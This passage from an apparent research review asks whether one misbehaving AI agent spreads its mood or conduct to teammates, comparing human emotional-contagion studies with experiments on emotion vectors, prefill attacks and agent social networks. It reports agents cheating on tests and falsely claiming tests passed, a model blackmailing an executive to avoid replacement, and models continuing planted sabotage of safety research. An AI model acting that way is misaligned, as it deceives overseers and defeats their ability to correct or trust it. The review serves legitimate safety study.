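Most of these effects are reactions to how the member behaves rather than contagion of his own state. An insulted colleague may go quiet, and an exploited one may become angry. The gloomy member most clearly passes on his own state. Felps and colleagues guess that he does less damage than a shirker or a bully because contagion harms a group less directly, but they knew of no study that had compared the three.

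The low-power condition has an obvious parallel among agents, since many can neither remove a teammate nor report one to a person. But what people do next depends on frustration and a wish to protect themselves. An agent that cannot remove a bad teammate, and has no equivalent of these feelings, might just carry on with its work.

The 2006 paper is a review with a theoretical model, so it cannot be the original report of an experiment. The Alabama State Bar's *Is One Bad Apple Too Many* repeats a popular claim that, in experiments, groups with a bad apple typically performed 30 to 40% worse, and wrongly credits those experiments to the paper.

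### Whether bad outweighs good

The theory also assumes that a bad member affects others more than an equally good one does. According to *Rotten to the core*, a 2007 University of Washington press release about the research, one or two good workers can't undo the harm that one bad worker can do to a group. Felps and colleagues base this assumption on a 2001 review by the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues, who concluded that bad events and feelings usually have larger and longer-lasting effects than comparable good ones. For example, the psychologist John Gottman's rule of thumb for marriages is that a couple needs five pleasant interactions for every unpleasant one. Dunlop and Lee found that staff misconduct in fast-food restaurants explained considerably more of the variation in work groups' results than voluntary helpfulness did.

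In the salary-committee experiment, however, unpleasant moods spread no more than pleasant ones. Felps and colleagues concede that this weakens their case somewhat. Barsade and Gibson still tell managers that there are some signs that negative emotions are more contagious.

The committee result is too imprecise to show whether good or bad moods spread more strongly. The pleasant roles moved students' self-rated mood by 0.15 points more than the unpleasant roles did, but the margin of error is at least 0.4 points either way, judging by how much individual students varied. Bad moods could therefore have the stronger effect by nearly 0.3 points, which is as large as the unpleasant actor's entire measured effect.

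The two sides also rely on evidence about different things. Baumeister's review is mainly about how strongly a bad event affects the person who experiences it, and someone can brood over an insult for a week without passing the mood on. *Positive Is Usually Good, Negative Is Not Always Bad* (Knight and Eisenkraft, 2015) drew on 39 studies of 2,799 groups and concluded that shared good moods usually help a group, while shared bad moods do not always harm it. A bad colleague plausibly does more damage than a good one can repair, but the case that bad moods are more contagious than good ones is much weaker.

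### Leaders' moods

A member's position may also give them more influence than the group's average predicts. *The contagious leader* (Sy, Côté and Saavedra, 2005) compared groups whose leaders were in a good mood with groups whose leaders were in a bad one. Groups with cheerful leaders were in a better mood, both individually and as a whole. They also coordinated better but put in less effort, so a leader's good mood may not be desirable when the work depends on effort.

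Sy and Choi (2013), in *Contagious leaders and followers*, proposed that a mood spreads first from the leader to the members and then among the members themselves. They studied 367 students in 102 groups. Moods converged less when members differed from the leader or from one another in how outgoing or anxious they were. They converged more when members liked the leader and one another, and when members were generally prone to catching emotions. The finding about liking is at odds with Hatfield and colleagues' report of decades of failed attempts to show that liking matters. One possible reason is that Sy and Choi studied existing groups, whose members had had time to form real likes and dislikes.

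People with less power sometimes have more emotional influence. In a 1990 experiment by Hsee and colleagues, the more powerful person caught more emotion from the less powerful one than the reverse. Sy and Choi suspect this happened because the powerful person had the role of a teacher, and people expect teachers to care how students feel. If they are right, the effect depends on what a leader's job involves as well as on rank.

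If people pay more attention to a leader, the group's mood will follow a weighted average in which the leader counts for more than an equal share. This moves the group's mood away from the plain average and toward the leader's, even if the leader's mood is neither bad nor extreme.

### The committee experiment as a test of averaging

The actor in the salary committee was not a leader, and the students did not see him as one. But a rough calculation, which is this report's and not Barsade's, suggests that the experiment does not prove an ordinary member can have disproportionate influence.

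Students rated the actor 2.70 points more pleasant in the pleasant roles than in the unpleasant ones. The average committee had 4.42 members, including the actor. If the students' moods had moved to the group's average, his change of manner would have shifted them by 2.70 ÷ 4.42, or about 0.61 points. The measured difference in their change of mood was 0.67, with a margin of error of at least 0.4, so it is statistically indistinguishable from 0.61.

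The main weakness of this calculation is that it mixes two scales. Both run from 1 to 9, but one measures how pleasant the actor seemed and the other measures how the students felt. If one point of visible pleasantness corresponded to only half a point of felt mood, averaging would predict a shift of about 0.31, and the students would have moved twice that far. So the calculation shows only that the best-known experiment does not by itself demonstrate an effect beyond averaging, and does not rule one out. A proper test would compare groups with the same average mood, some with one extreme member and some without.

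### One member who never changes

The calculation averages only once, but people in a half-hour meeting respond to one another repeatedly. It also doesn't account for the actor's unusual behavior of keeping up his mood whatever the others did.

Suppose that one member never changes and that the rest start out in the same mood. In each round, every other member moves to a weighted average, giving weight w to the unmoving member and 1 − w to the rest of the group, including themselves. Each round then closes a fraction w of the remaining gap, so after t rounds the share of the gap that remains is

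(1 − w)<sup>t</sup>.

In a team of five whose members all pay equal attention to everyone, w is 0.2. The gap shrinks by 20% each round, so it is 67% smaller after five rounds and about 99% smaller after 20. A leader with a weight of 0.4 would close 92% of the gap in five rounds, but the group would end up in the same place.

If the unmoving member had averaged like everyone else, all five would have ended at the plain mean, a fifth of the way towards his starting mood. He has more influence than that only because his mood never changes. A stubbornly cheerful member would move the group just as far as a stubbornly gloomy one. So one member moving the group further than the average predicts is not in itself evidence that bad behaviour is especially contagious.

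### Adding an anchor

In this model the others eventually give in completely, which is not what people usually do. In 1990 the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published a model of opinion change in which people never quite let go of their initial view. Applied to mood, it gives each person an anchor, a, which is the weight that their own starting mood keeps in every round:

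new mood = a × starting mood + (1 − a) × [w × unmoving member's mood + (1 − w) × current mood]

Set the starting mood at 0 and the unmoving member's mood at 1. The others stop changing when the new mood equals the current one. Calling that final value p gives p = (1 − a) × [w + (1 − w)p], and therefore

p = (1 − a)w / [1 − (1 − a)(1 − w)].

The final pull, p, is the share of the distance that the others end up travelling.

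| Anchor (a) | Final pull of an ordinary member (w = 0.2) | Final pull of a leader (w = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

Even a weak anchor makes a large difference, because it acts in every round. With an anchor of 0.1, the others keep more than a third of their initial distance from the stubborn member, however long the meeting lasts. With an anchor of 0.5, the stubborn member moves them by 0.17, which is less than the 0.20 that plain averaging predicts. In a team of five whose members pay equal attention to everyone, one stubborn member moves the others further than plain averaging predicts only if their anchor is below about 0.44.

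The students in the salary committee closed about a quarter of the distance to the actor (0.67 out of 2.70, with the same caveat about scales). An anchor of about 0.4 would produce this in the long run, but so would a single round of averaging with no anchor, or several rounds in which the students gave him little attention. One measurement at the end of a meeting cannot distinguish these explanations. Measurements over time could, because anchored moods level off partway while unanchored ones keep moving. Removing the actor would be even more informative, because in the model members return to where they started only if they are anchored, and otherwise stay where they are.

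The model also assumes that people's moods change most when they differ most from the moods of others, but *Leadership and the contagion of affect*, a review, concludes that contagion is stronger when the moods of leader and follower already match. If that holds for other members too, someone whose mood is very different from everyone else's may have less influence than the model predicts.

An agent with a fixed system prompt can resemble the member who never changes. The model rereads the prompt each time it responds, and teammates' messages do not normally alter the prompt. An agent told to win by any means therefore gets the same instruction in round 20 as in round 1, while its teammates may be adjusting to its behavior. The resemblance is imperfect because later text can weaken the prompt's effect.

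The teammates' dispositions from training can act as anchors, because conversation does not undo them, and so can their system prompts. The formula requires a constant anchor, but this one could weaken as the deviant's messages take up more of a teammate's context.

Averaging also describes tone more naturally than conduct. An agent's messages can become slightly gloomier, but on each task it either cheats or doesn't, so the model can apply only to how often it cheats. To produce the jump from 4% to 94% in Vaid's experiment in a single round, the model would need a weight of about 0.94 and almost no anchor. Permission to cheat, or a method to copy, would explain the jump more simply.

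## How one agent's output changes the next agent's behaviour

Suppose a deviant coding agent cheats to pass a faulty test and submits the code with a short note. Ordinary software saves the code and the note to the team's shared record. When a teammate later asks to read the record, the software adds its contents to the teammate's context, after the system prompt and the task, and nothing else passes between the two agents.

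From that context the model calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text, usually a word or part of a word. The software picks one piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the calculation again. Each step therefore draws from

P(next piece | context, weights).

Reading a teammate's entry in the record changes an agent's context but not its weights. This can raise the agent's chance of cheating from 4% to 94%, as in Vaid's experiments. If the software deleted the entry and everything the agent had written since reading it, the agent's chance of cheating would return to its earlier level.

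Software also labels each part of the context as the system prompt, a user's message, the model's own earlier output or a tool's result. A file that a teammate wrote is normally labelled as a tool's result, and some models respond quite differently to the same words when they have a different label.

### What a teammate's text can supply

The entry in the record may supply a method, such as code that passes the faulty test. A teammate can copy that code without becoming more willing to cheat, since it may already have been willing and only lacked a method. People also pick up shortcuts from colleagues this way. Catching a mood is different because a mood affects whatever the person does next, while a trick for one test is useless on most others. If the teammate also cheats on new tasks, that needs a further explanation.

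The next agent may also treat the entry, and perhaps the label "accepted", as evidence of what the team permits. The nearest human process is learning a group's norms by watching what others get away with. It somewhat resembles social comparison but has very little in common with mimicry. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tested how statements about permission affect cheating. Five models played puzzles in which they could cheat by opening a hidden solution file or exploiting a bug. Telling the models to follow the rules reduced cheating, and explicitly forbidding cheating reduced it further, though not to zero.

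A message can give an instruction, much like a request or an order between colleagues. Contagion doesn't require a request, as in the salary committee, where the actor never asked anyone to adopt a bad mood.

Less obviously, a model can take on a character from the text it reads. Models learn from human writing to continue a text in the way it began, so a model given a record of bad behaviour can continue that behaviour. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, separated this effect from mere exposure to bad advice. They gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless financial advice and then asked it 64 questions, many of them unrelated to money. The advice appeared either as a series of questions and answers that ended with a blank for the model to fill in, or as documents to consult that contained the same answers. Fewer than 1% of the model's answers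 were misaligned when it was given the documents, and the figure was 30 percentage points higher when it was given the questions and answers. Reckless advice about extreme sports produced almost the same gap.

Liu and colleagues then asked the model to keep to the style, attitude and decision rule of the documents. With harmful financial documents, this request raised misaligned answers from 0% to 54%. The request had no effect with sensible documents of the same length, so the model needed both a bad example and a cue to continue it. Gemini followed such a cue about as readily when the example was labelled as a tool's result as when it was labelled as Gemini's own earlier output. Grok 4.1, a model from xAI, gave misaligned answers 35% of the time when the financial advice was labelled as its own, but less than 2% of the time when the advice was labelled as a tool's result. GPT-5.5, Claude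 Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 were no more misaligned after the questions and answers than after the documents.

The system prompt was a strong defence in Gemini. When asked to follow the bad example, the model gave misaligned answers 40% to 56% of the time. When a system message described the material as untrusted evidence, none of the 105 answers in any condition was misaligned.

The closest human parallel to a model continuing a character is an actor staying in role, or perhaps someone behaving consistently with what he believes he did yesterday. Neither involves catching another person's feelings. Researchers test for this by planting misbehaviour in what looks like the model's own past. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave four Claude models a record of reasoning and actions that began an attempt to sabotage safety research. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases,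 Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and a preview of Opus 4.7 in 0%. None of the models sabotaged research unprompted.

These rates may be low partly because models can tell that they did not write the planted turns. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether it had written such turns, and it denied writing them in 88% of the misaligned histories. This figure lacks a proper control. A model might deny writing anything disgraceful, and researchers cannot easily obtain extreme misbehaviour that the model really did produce for comparison. A better-controlled test planted harmless opinions, such as a preference for blockbuster games in a model that normally chose indie ones. Opus 4.5 recognised 9% to 35% of these plants, depending on where they appeared, and raised no false alarms. It also often returned to its usual preference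 without recognising the plant, much as an anchored group member drifts back towards a starting mood.

In most teams, a teammate's message does not look like the reading agent's own earlier output, but it can when one agent takes over another's unfinished work and inherits the transcript. Vaid's agents read the cheat in a file, and no message asked them to continue it. Evidence from Liu and colleagues suggests that this is a weak cue for adopting a character. The file probably influenced those agents by showing them a method or signalling that cheating was allowed, though models vary a good deal.

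Text also has an emotional tone, and tone is the only feature of the text whose human parallel is emotional contagion itself, in the limited form it takes in text chat. Roth and colleagues raised the emotional pressure in their puzzles by telling some models only to win, others that they would be punished for losing, and others that their existence depended on winning. Cheating changed little overall, and the Claude and Gemini models cheated less under greater pressure. The test is indirect because the wording raised the stakes and did not express a teammate's mood, but it is a reason not to assume that an agent will become alarmed when it reads alarming words.

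### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Tone could matter more if something inside a model worked like a mood. The main evidence comes from Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (April 2026), which studies Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations, the internal numbers a model calculates from its context to produce each piece of output.

The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "proud". They had the model write short stories in which characters experienced each emotion, then fed the stories back in and recorded the activations. An emotion vector is a difference between averages, as the philosopher Iwan Williams explains in a critique of the study, *Do bots feel bad?* (2026):

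"desperate" vector = average activations for stories about desperation − average activations for stories about the other emotions.

The vectors responded most strongly to passages that expressed the matching emotion, not only to emotional words. When a user reported taking a dose of Tylenol and asked for advice, the "afraid" vector grew stronger and the "calm" vector grew weaker as the researchers raised the dose to dangerous levels. The main dimension along which the 171 vectors differed correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is.

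To find out whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers steered the model, which means adding some amount of a vector to the activations while the model works:

steered activations = ordinary activations + strength × vector.

In one set of tests, an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from emails that the company was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it used blackmail 22% of the time. Adding the "desperate" vector raised that rate, and adding "calm" lowered it. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) gives the rates as 72% with "desperate" and zero with "calm". Anthropic reports that the released model rarely behaves this way.

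Unpleasant emotions had mixed effects on blackmail. Weakening the "nervous" vector increased it, perhaps because the model had less reason to hesitate. Adding a moderate amount of "angry" also increased it, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage. According to Williams, adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail.

The same two vectors affected cheating. In one task, the model had to write a function to sum a list of numbers within an impossibly short time limit. The "desperate" vector rose with each failure, spiked when the model considered a shortcut that worked only on the test data, and subsided once the tests passed. Across a set of similar tasks, adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating and adding the "calm" vector reduced it.

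When the researchers subtracted "calm", the model cheated amid outbursts in capital letters. Adding "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the text showed no emotion and the reasoning read as methodical. These cases fit the contagion analogy poorly, because people can pick up a colleague's bad mood from his face and voice, but another agent reading this text would see the cheating without any sign of emotion.

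The vectors are also mainly local. They reflect the emotion most relevant to what the model is writing or about to write. They do not keep a running record of the model's own state, so they differ from a mood, which outlasts its cause. If the model writes a story about a frightened character, for example, the vectors reflect the character's emotions and may return to reflecting the assistant's own state when the story ends.

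The model uses the same mechanism for its own emotions and other people's. In the blackmail test, the "desperate" vector became active when the model read the executive's pleading emails, and again when it reasoned about its own position. This may be a counterpart to mimicry, since one pattern is used both to read an emotion and to express it. But Williams notes that the model keeps separate representations for the speaker and the other party, so it can register a teammate's desperation without writing desperately itself.

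The steering experiments do not settle whether it would, because the researchers added the vector directly rather than relying on a teammate's tone to activate it.

### Results on open models

Outside researchers cannot inspect Claude's activations, so they have repeated the work on models whose weights are public. *Gemotions* followed Anthropic's method with all 171 emotions on Google's Gemma 4 31B and found that the emotions were arranged similarly, with pleasantness again the main dimension. Steering had much less effect than in Anthropic's study. The model chose blackmail in 86% of runs without steering, 89% with desperation added and 82% with calm added. With 100 runs in each condition, chance could produce differences of that size.

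Jeong steered nine much smaller models, and an independent classifier detected the intended change in the text's emotion in 37 of 40 cases. However, the emotion vectors had a weaker structure, and the vectors for "happy" and "sad" did not point in opposite directions in any of the models. The study measured how the text sounded, which is weak evidence about misconduct.

In *Breaking Bad*, the most informative follow-up on cheating, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) had three open models write stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano or recovering lost data, that were going well or badly. The stories contained no cheating and no emotional words. The difference between the two sets gave a vector for "this task is going badly". The vector's activation rose as the model read about more failed attempts, levelling off at about ten attempts, but did not rise when a different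 number in the same sentence increased.

They then subtracted various vectors from the activations of Qwen3.6-27B, a model from Alibaba, while it worked on a coding task with contradictory tests. The strength was always a quarter of the overall size of the activations.

| Vector subtracted | Runs in which the model cheated |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task is impossible | 80% |
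| Task is hard but progressing | 77% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task is going badly | 39% |
| Mood part of "going badly" | 33% |
| Task part of "going badly" | 70% |

The last two rows come from splitting the "going badly" vector into the part that overlaps with 53 emotion vectors and the remainder. The emotional part alone reduced cheating the most. Its closest matches were the vectors for desperate, overwhelmed, ashamed and frustrated, so a mix of distressed emotions seems to have mattered more than desperation by itself.

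The doses were about ten times larger than the natural rise before a cheat, so the natural state probably accounts for only some of the cheating. Doubling the dose stopped the cheating, but then the model often claimed that tests had passed when they had just failed. The three models also differed. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the vector was as high in runs that failed honestly as in runs that cheated, although subtracting it still reduced cheating.

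### Emotion, situation or role

In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026), Hiranya Peiris suggests that a vector made from stories about desperate people may represent their situation, with few options left and no way forward, rather than desperation itself. Because people describe such situations in emotional language, representations of the emotion and the situation would overlap, and steering with the emotion would work only to the extent of that overlap.

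Peiris draws on Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, in which vectors for pleasant emotions made destructive actions more likely and vectors for unpleasant ones made the model stop and think. Yet the report also found that desperation rose before cheating. In one episode, the model faced a proof that could not be completed. Desperation fell when the model settled on a trivial way out, and "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris argues that a change of situation, from being stuck to having a plan, explains all this more simply than a series of emotions does.

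The argument is strong, but some of its evidence also fits the emotional reading. People also feel satisfied with wrong answers, and fear and anger are both unpleasant but make people behave differently. Peiris also cites the fact that a model steered towards desperation can sound composed, but desperate people sometimes do too. The Qwen results slightly favour the emotional reading, since the emotional part of the vector reduced cheating more than the task part did. They don't settle the question, because emotion vectors would also pick up the situation if Peiris is right.

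*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) used the story method on 1,036 pairs of opposites, including formality and casualness, and hardiness and helplessness. The resulting vectors steered models from three families towards almost all of these concepts. Being able to steer a model with a vector for desperation may therefore show only that the model represents the concept, as it does formality. By itself, it isn't evidence of anything like a mood.

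Williams proposes a more demanding standard. In people and animals, a bad mood biases attention, memory and judgement. A sad person, for example, recalls more unpleasant events and interprets ambiguous situations more pessimistically. None of the three main studies Williams reviews, including Anthropic's, tested for such biases. Williams also points out that the same vectors are active when Claude answers sadly in its normal voice and when a user asks it to play a sad character. The model might hold something like a belief about how its character feels, as an actor does, and write accordingly.

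For a team, the dispute matters mainly because the two readings imply different precautions. If distress causes cheating, calming the agent should help. But if the situation causes it, an agent with no honest way to finish its task may cheat even when calm, and its developers would do better to give it an acceptable way to stop.

### How long the influence lasts

Distress can build up over a conversation, which may seem odd if emotion vectors are local. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) reports that Gemma 27B's expressed frustration rose from 1.5 to 5.5 over eight turns, on a scale where 5 counts as high. Such distress was rare outside Google's Gemma and Gemini models. In Qwen, the "going badly" vector rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the activations' size over the ten turns before the model cheated.

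The two findings are compatible, because the model recalculates its state from a transcript that keeps getting longer. By the eighth turn, the transcript contains seven turns of rejection and the model's own complaints about them. This text sustains the state, as lingering hormones or a tense body might in a person. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) gives some support to this. Agents showed lingering emotion and gradual recovery when software stored an emotional state and updated it each turn, but showed neither when the software worked out the emotion from each turn alone.

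The state may not persist even when the text is still in view. After Qwen cheated, its "going badly" vector fell to 0.8%, close to its level on solvable tasks, even though it had failed only a few turns earlier. In runs where it kept failing without cheating, the vector was still at 5.6% at the end. The state seems to follow the latest developments in the task, whereas a person can stay irritable after the problem has gone away.

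An agent can pass on text exactly, though it has no face or body to convey a mood. A message therefore weakens as it moves through a team only if an agent rewords it, shortens it or leaves it out.

A model's context has limited room, so when it fills up, the software commonly has the model summarise the earlier work and continue from the summary. The summary is likely to keep a trick that passed a test, because the next stage of work needs it, and to drop the agent's exasperation. If so, methods should survive summarising better than tone does, though even text on an unrelated subject can sometimes carry a bias.

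Unlike people, agents can be reset. The software starts the agent with a fresh context, which removes the influence completely unless somebody saved it. But many agents keep notes or a memory file, and a new agent that reads a deviant entry there receives it at full strength, possibly long after the agent that wrote it has stopped running.

Roth and colleagues show that an agent's memory of its own actions can strongly affect what it does later, though they studied single agents rather than teams. They had three models play ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a row, remembering all the earlier games, with the answer hidden in a file they could find. The models often played several games before they first cheated, but after that they almost always cheated again.

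A model that has found the file may keep cheating because it remembers where the file is, which is a simpler explanation than the researchers' description of cheating as "addictive". The model might also take its earlier cheating as a sign that nobody minds, or as part of the character it is playing. Erasing only the file's location from the model's memory, while keeping the record that it cheated, would help to separate the effect of remembering the location from the other two explanations.

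## Spread of emotional tone and personality among agents

The most literal test of the analogy is to make one agent alarmed, hostile or ruthless and measure whether the agents around it change in the same direction. Researchers have done this in simulated crowds and in games, and have looked for the same pattern on a social network for agents. Tone spreads in some of these settings. Dispositions also shift, but it is often unclear how much of the shift the deviant agent caused.

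### Alarm in a simulated crowd

The crowds in *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* have 10 to 26 members. The language model that controls each member, usually Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, does not see the scene. Software works out what the member could perceive, such as a fearful face within 8 metres or a scream within 20, and describes it in a short text. The model also receives the member's personality, current emotional state and notes on six recent events. About every three seconds it chooses the member's expression, gesture, voice and movement, and sets a target for the emotional state, which consists of a score for pleasantness and one for energy, each from −1 to 1. The software then moves the state halfway to the target:

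new state = ½ × current state + ½ × target.

If a neutral member's target for pleasantness stays at −0.6, its pleasantness falls over three steps to −0.3, then −0.45, then about −0.53. No rule copies an emotion from one member to another, so alarm spreads only if the model rates what a member perceives as alarming. The software stores each member's emotional state between steps, so these agents have a lingering mood that an ordinary coding agent lacks.

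The clearest test placed 26 members in an 80-metre lane, with four panicked ones at one end. Panic travelled along the lane at about a metre per second. Of the members who started within 12 metres of the panicked group, 97% panicked at some point. In successive 12-metre bands, the figure fell to 69%, 31%, 21% and 15%. This fits the prediction that the effect fades with distance, although the panic reached between 19% and 100% of the lane, depending on the run.

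When the software hid every expression from the other members, they spent 9% of their time in panic instead of 60%, so they were reacting mainly to one another. Members were in panic 80% of the time when they could see an alarmed gesture, compared with 60% when they could see a fearful face. Based on its logged reasoning, the model seems to have treated a shielding or pointing gesture as evidence of danger, and a fearful face as evidence only of how someone felt. This resembles social comparison much more than mimicry.

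A second scenario, in which 24 members evacuate a building, gives weaker evidence. One member started in a panic and the crowd's mood worsened. But once the analysis controlled for differences between runs and the passage of time, alarmed neighbours no longer predicted how a member's state would change next. The setting was alarming enough that crowds panicked even with no panicked member at the start. They did so 30% of the time when their average neuroticism was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, 83% of the time when it was 0.6, and 92% when it was 0.9. A crowd with an average of 0.5 and one panicked member panicked 77% of the time, not much more than those figures would suggest without one.

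In a longer version, members gathered in a safe area after leaving the building. The alarmed share rose from 5% to 47% within 20 seconds and then settled at about 22%. An epidemic model fitted to these runs gave a median reproduction number of 1.4, meaning that one alarmed member in an otherwise calm crowd would alarm an average of 1.4 others before calming down. The alarm persisted because this number is above 1. However, the model assumes that all new alarm comes from other members, so the estimate also includes any alarm caused by the setting.

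The emotion that spread also depended on the personalities of those exposed to it. In another scenario, angry members provoked a crowd that was trying to pass through a narrow gate. In a crowd of disagreeable members, signs of anger appeared 31% of the time with no provocateurs and 54% of the time with four. In an ordinary crowd, anger rose only from 8% to 14%, while fear rose from 30% to 45%. People also sometimes respond to an angry face with fear.

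Calm members reduced panic only slightly. The experimenter replaced two or four ordinary members of the evacuating crowd with calm, organised ones, who called out reassurance almost constantly. The rest of the crowd spent 75% of its time in panic with two calm members and 69% with four, compared with 77% with none. Visible signs of alarm fell further, from 46% to 31%. The study suggests that the model may give alarming cues more weight than reassuring ones. That would fit the prediction that bad spreads more than good, but the test was uneven because the calm members were contradicting an alarm that everyone could perceive.

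The choice of model mattered more than the calm members did. When OpenAI's GPT-4o mini controlled the crowd in the lane, no ordinary member panicked in 20 runs. The members who were supposed to start the panic showed alarm only 3% of the time, compared with 98% under Gemini, so the others had almost nothing to react to. The result doesn't show that GPT-4o mini would ignore a convincing panic, and in a separate test the model rated an alarming scene as clearly unpleasant.

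A larger limitation is that the system prompt told the model to role-play a person in a moving crowd. A model trained on many descriptions of panics can act one out even if it has no tendency to pick up a teammate's tone while writing code.

### Hostility on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network, launched in January 2026, where agents post, comment and vote while people can only watch. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared its first month of activity, including about a million posts and three million comments by 148,000 agents, with activity on Reddit. They had a language model label the main emotion in each text and mark the text as hostile if it insulted or confronted someone, but not if it merely disagreed.

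The agents expressed more joy and trust and less anger than people did. Hostile posts were about equally common on Moltbook and Reddit, but hostile comments were much more common on Reddit. Most hostile comments on Moltbook received no reply, and the replies were mainly neutral.

Hostility nevertheless tended to cluster. On Moltbook, 13.7% of the comments under hostile posts were hostile, compared with 3.6% under other posts. When the first comment was hostile, 25.9% of later ones were too, compared with 11.1% otherwise. Feng and colleagues call this contagion, but nobody assigned hostility to posts at random, and a quarrelsome subject could produce both a hostile post and hostile comments. The commenters may also have been attacking a rude author rather than adopting the author's tone, an ambiguity also found in studies of irritable groups of people. The study gives these figures only for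 agents, so it cannot show whether hostility spreads more or less among agents than among people.

Since most hostile comments received no reply, the reproduction factor for direct replies must have been well below 1. Agents could still have picked up hostility from comments they read but did not answer.

In *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026) analysed 2.9 million Moltbook posts and 1.5 million comments from January to May. Negative posts drew 3.6 times as many comments as neutral ones. About 30% of the replies to negative posts and comments were negative, 53% were neutral and 17% were positive. The researchers conclude that the agents mostly neutralise negativity.

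Their own figures suggest a different reading, because 54% of all comments were neutral and replies to negative texts were no more likely to be. Those replies were more often negative (30%, compared with 20% of all comments) and less often positive (17%, compared with 27%). Some tone therefore carried over, but weakly, and here too the subject under discussion could explain it. Ben chaabane and colleagues found little evidence that negative posts affected comments on the following day more than on the same day.

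Agents' baseline tone is positive. In a much smaller sample, *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) classed 37% of posts and 49% of comments as positive, and 8% of posts and 5% of comments as negative. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) found that conversations between models were more positive than human chat, and suggests that agents may amplify each other's optimism. If so, a team's tone may become more positive even when no member is unusual, which would make a cheerful agent's effect harder to detect than a gloomy one's.

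### Trait scores before and after a game

Chang and colleagues, a team at IBM Research, looked for changes in disposition rather than tone, using their questionnaires before and after play.

The three players in each game ran on the same model and played five rounds. In each round, the players each sent one short message, then chose whether to cooperate with or defect against each opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperated got 3 points each and two who defected got 1 each, but if one defected and the other cooperated, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0. In chicken, mutual defection was the worst outcome for both players. In the stag hunt, cooperating scored highest if the other player cooperated too, so players had more reason to defect out of distrust than out of greed. In some versions of the prisoner's dilemma, players were warned that the lowest scorer would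 be shut down.

In all-default games, every system prompt described a competitive game player who should follow the rules. In mixed games, one player kept that prompt, another had the malicious, win-by-any-means prompt, and the third had a benevolent prompt that asked it to value honesty and the well-being of others. The researchers tracked changes only in default players. They scored six prosocial traits (such as agreeableness), four antisocial traits (such as Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate people), and two attitudes to risk, drawing on sets of 1,000 yes/no questions per trait. Most of the study's more than 3,500 games tested countermeasures, and about 940 are relevant to the comparison between all-default and mixed games.

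| Model | Agreeableness, all-default | Agreeableness, mixed | Machiavellianism, all-default | Machiavellianism, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.17 | −0.32 | +0.06 | +0.36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.09 | −0.15 | +0.14 | +0.25 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.04 | +0.03 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

The figures are changes in score on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama's rise of 0.06 is not statistically significant. Averaged over all four antisocial traits, Llama's scores rose by about 0.1 in all-default games and 0.35 in mixed ones. DeepSeek's rose by 0.14 and 0.23, so its drift without a malicious player was more than half as large as its drift with one. The other two models show little evidence of contagion. gpt-oss hardly changed, though it became slightly more willing to cooperate with other AIs. Qwen became less antisocial in both kinds of game, although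 its scores on some prosocial traits fell.

Chang and colleagues' data do not fit well with their suggestion that the system prompt loses influence as a conversation grows. The games were short, and Llama, which drifted most, had the shortest transcripts, at about 1,200 tokens (words or parts of words). Repeating the system prompt also made the drift worse, whereas reminding agents of their original traits usually reduced it. The models may instead have been taking on the competitive character that even the default prompt describes, which some models do much more readily than others.

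Agents also answered the questionnaires with the game still in their context, so their answers may reflect how a player in that game would respond rather than how they would behave in an unrelated task. The study compared all-default games with mixed games using trait scores, not how often players cooperated or lied.

One of the published transcripts suggests why decisions would be more informative. A default player running on Llama cooperated with both opponents, one of whom defected. The default player objected, and the defector made no promise to stop. In the next round the default player defected against that opponent but kept cooperating with the other. This looks like retaliation, since a player that had caught a ruthless disposition would presumably have defected against both. A single transcript proves little, but analyzing each player's choices towards each opponent across hundreds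 of games could distinguish the two explanations.

The mixed games also don't isolate the malicious player's effect, because they replace two default players at once, one with a malicious player and one with a benevolent player. The benevolent player may have weakened the malicious player's influence, or strengthened it by trusting the malicious player and losing points where the default player could see. In DeepSeek, the benevolent and default players had similar trait scores before play, so the malicious player was probably the more important change. Measuring its effect properly would require games with two default players and one malicious player, and others with two default players and one benevolent player.

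Most default players had little room to become nicer, so the mixed games in Llama and DeepSeek, where the bad influence prevailed, are weak evidence that bad influences are stronger than good ones. In the games for which the study reports starting traits, at least 97% of default players in every model began with an agreeableness score above 0.85.

### Cooperative seed agents

In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a good influence can spread. They used a game in which two teams of five repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Before each choice, team members speak in turn and then decide by majority vote. The researchers trained a copy of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on dialogues in which another model argued persuasively for cooperation, then placed this "seed" agent among four untrained copies.

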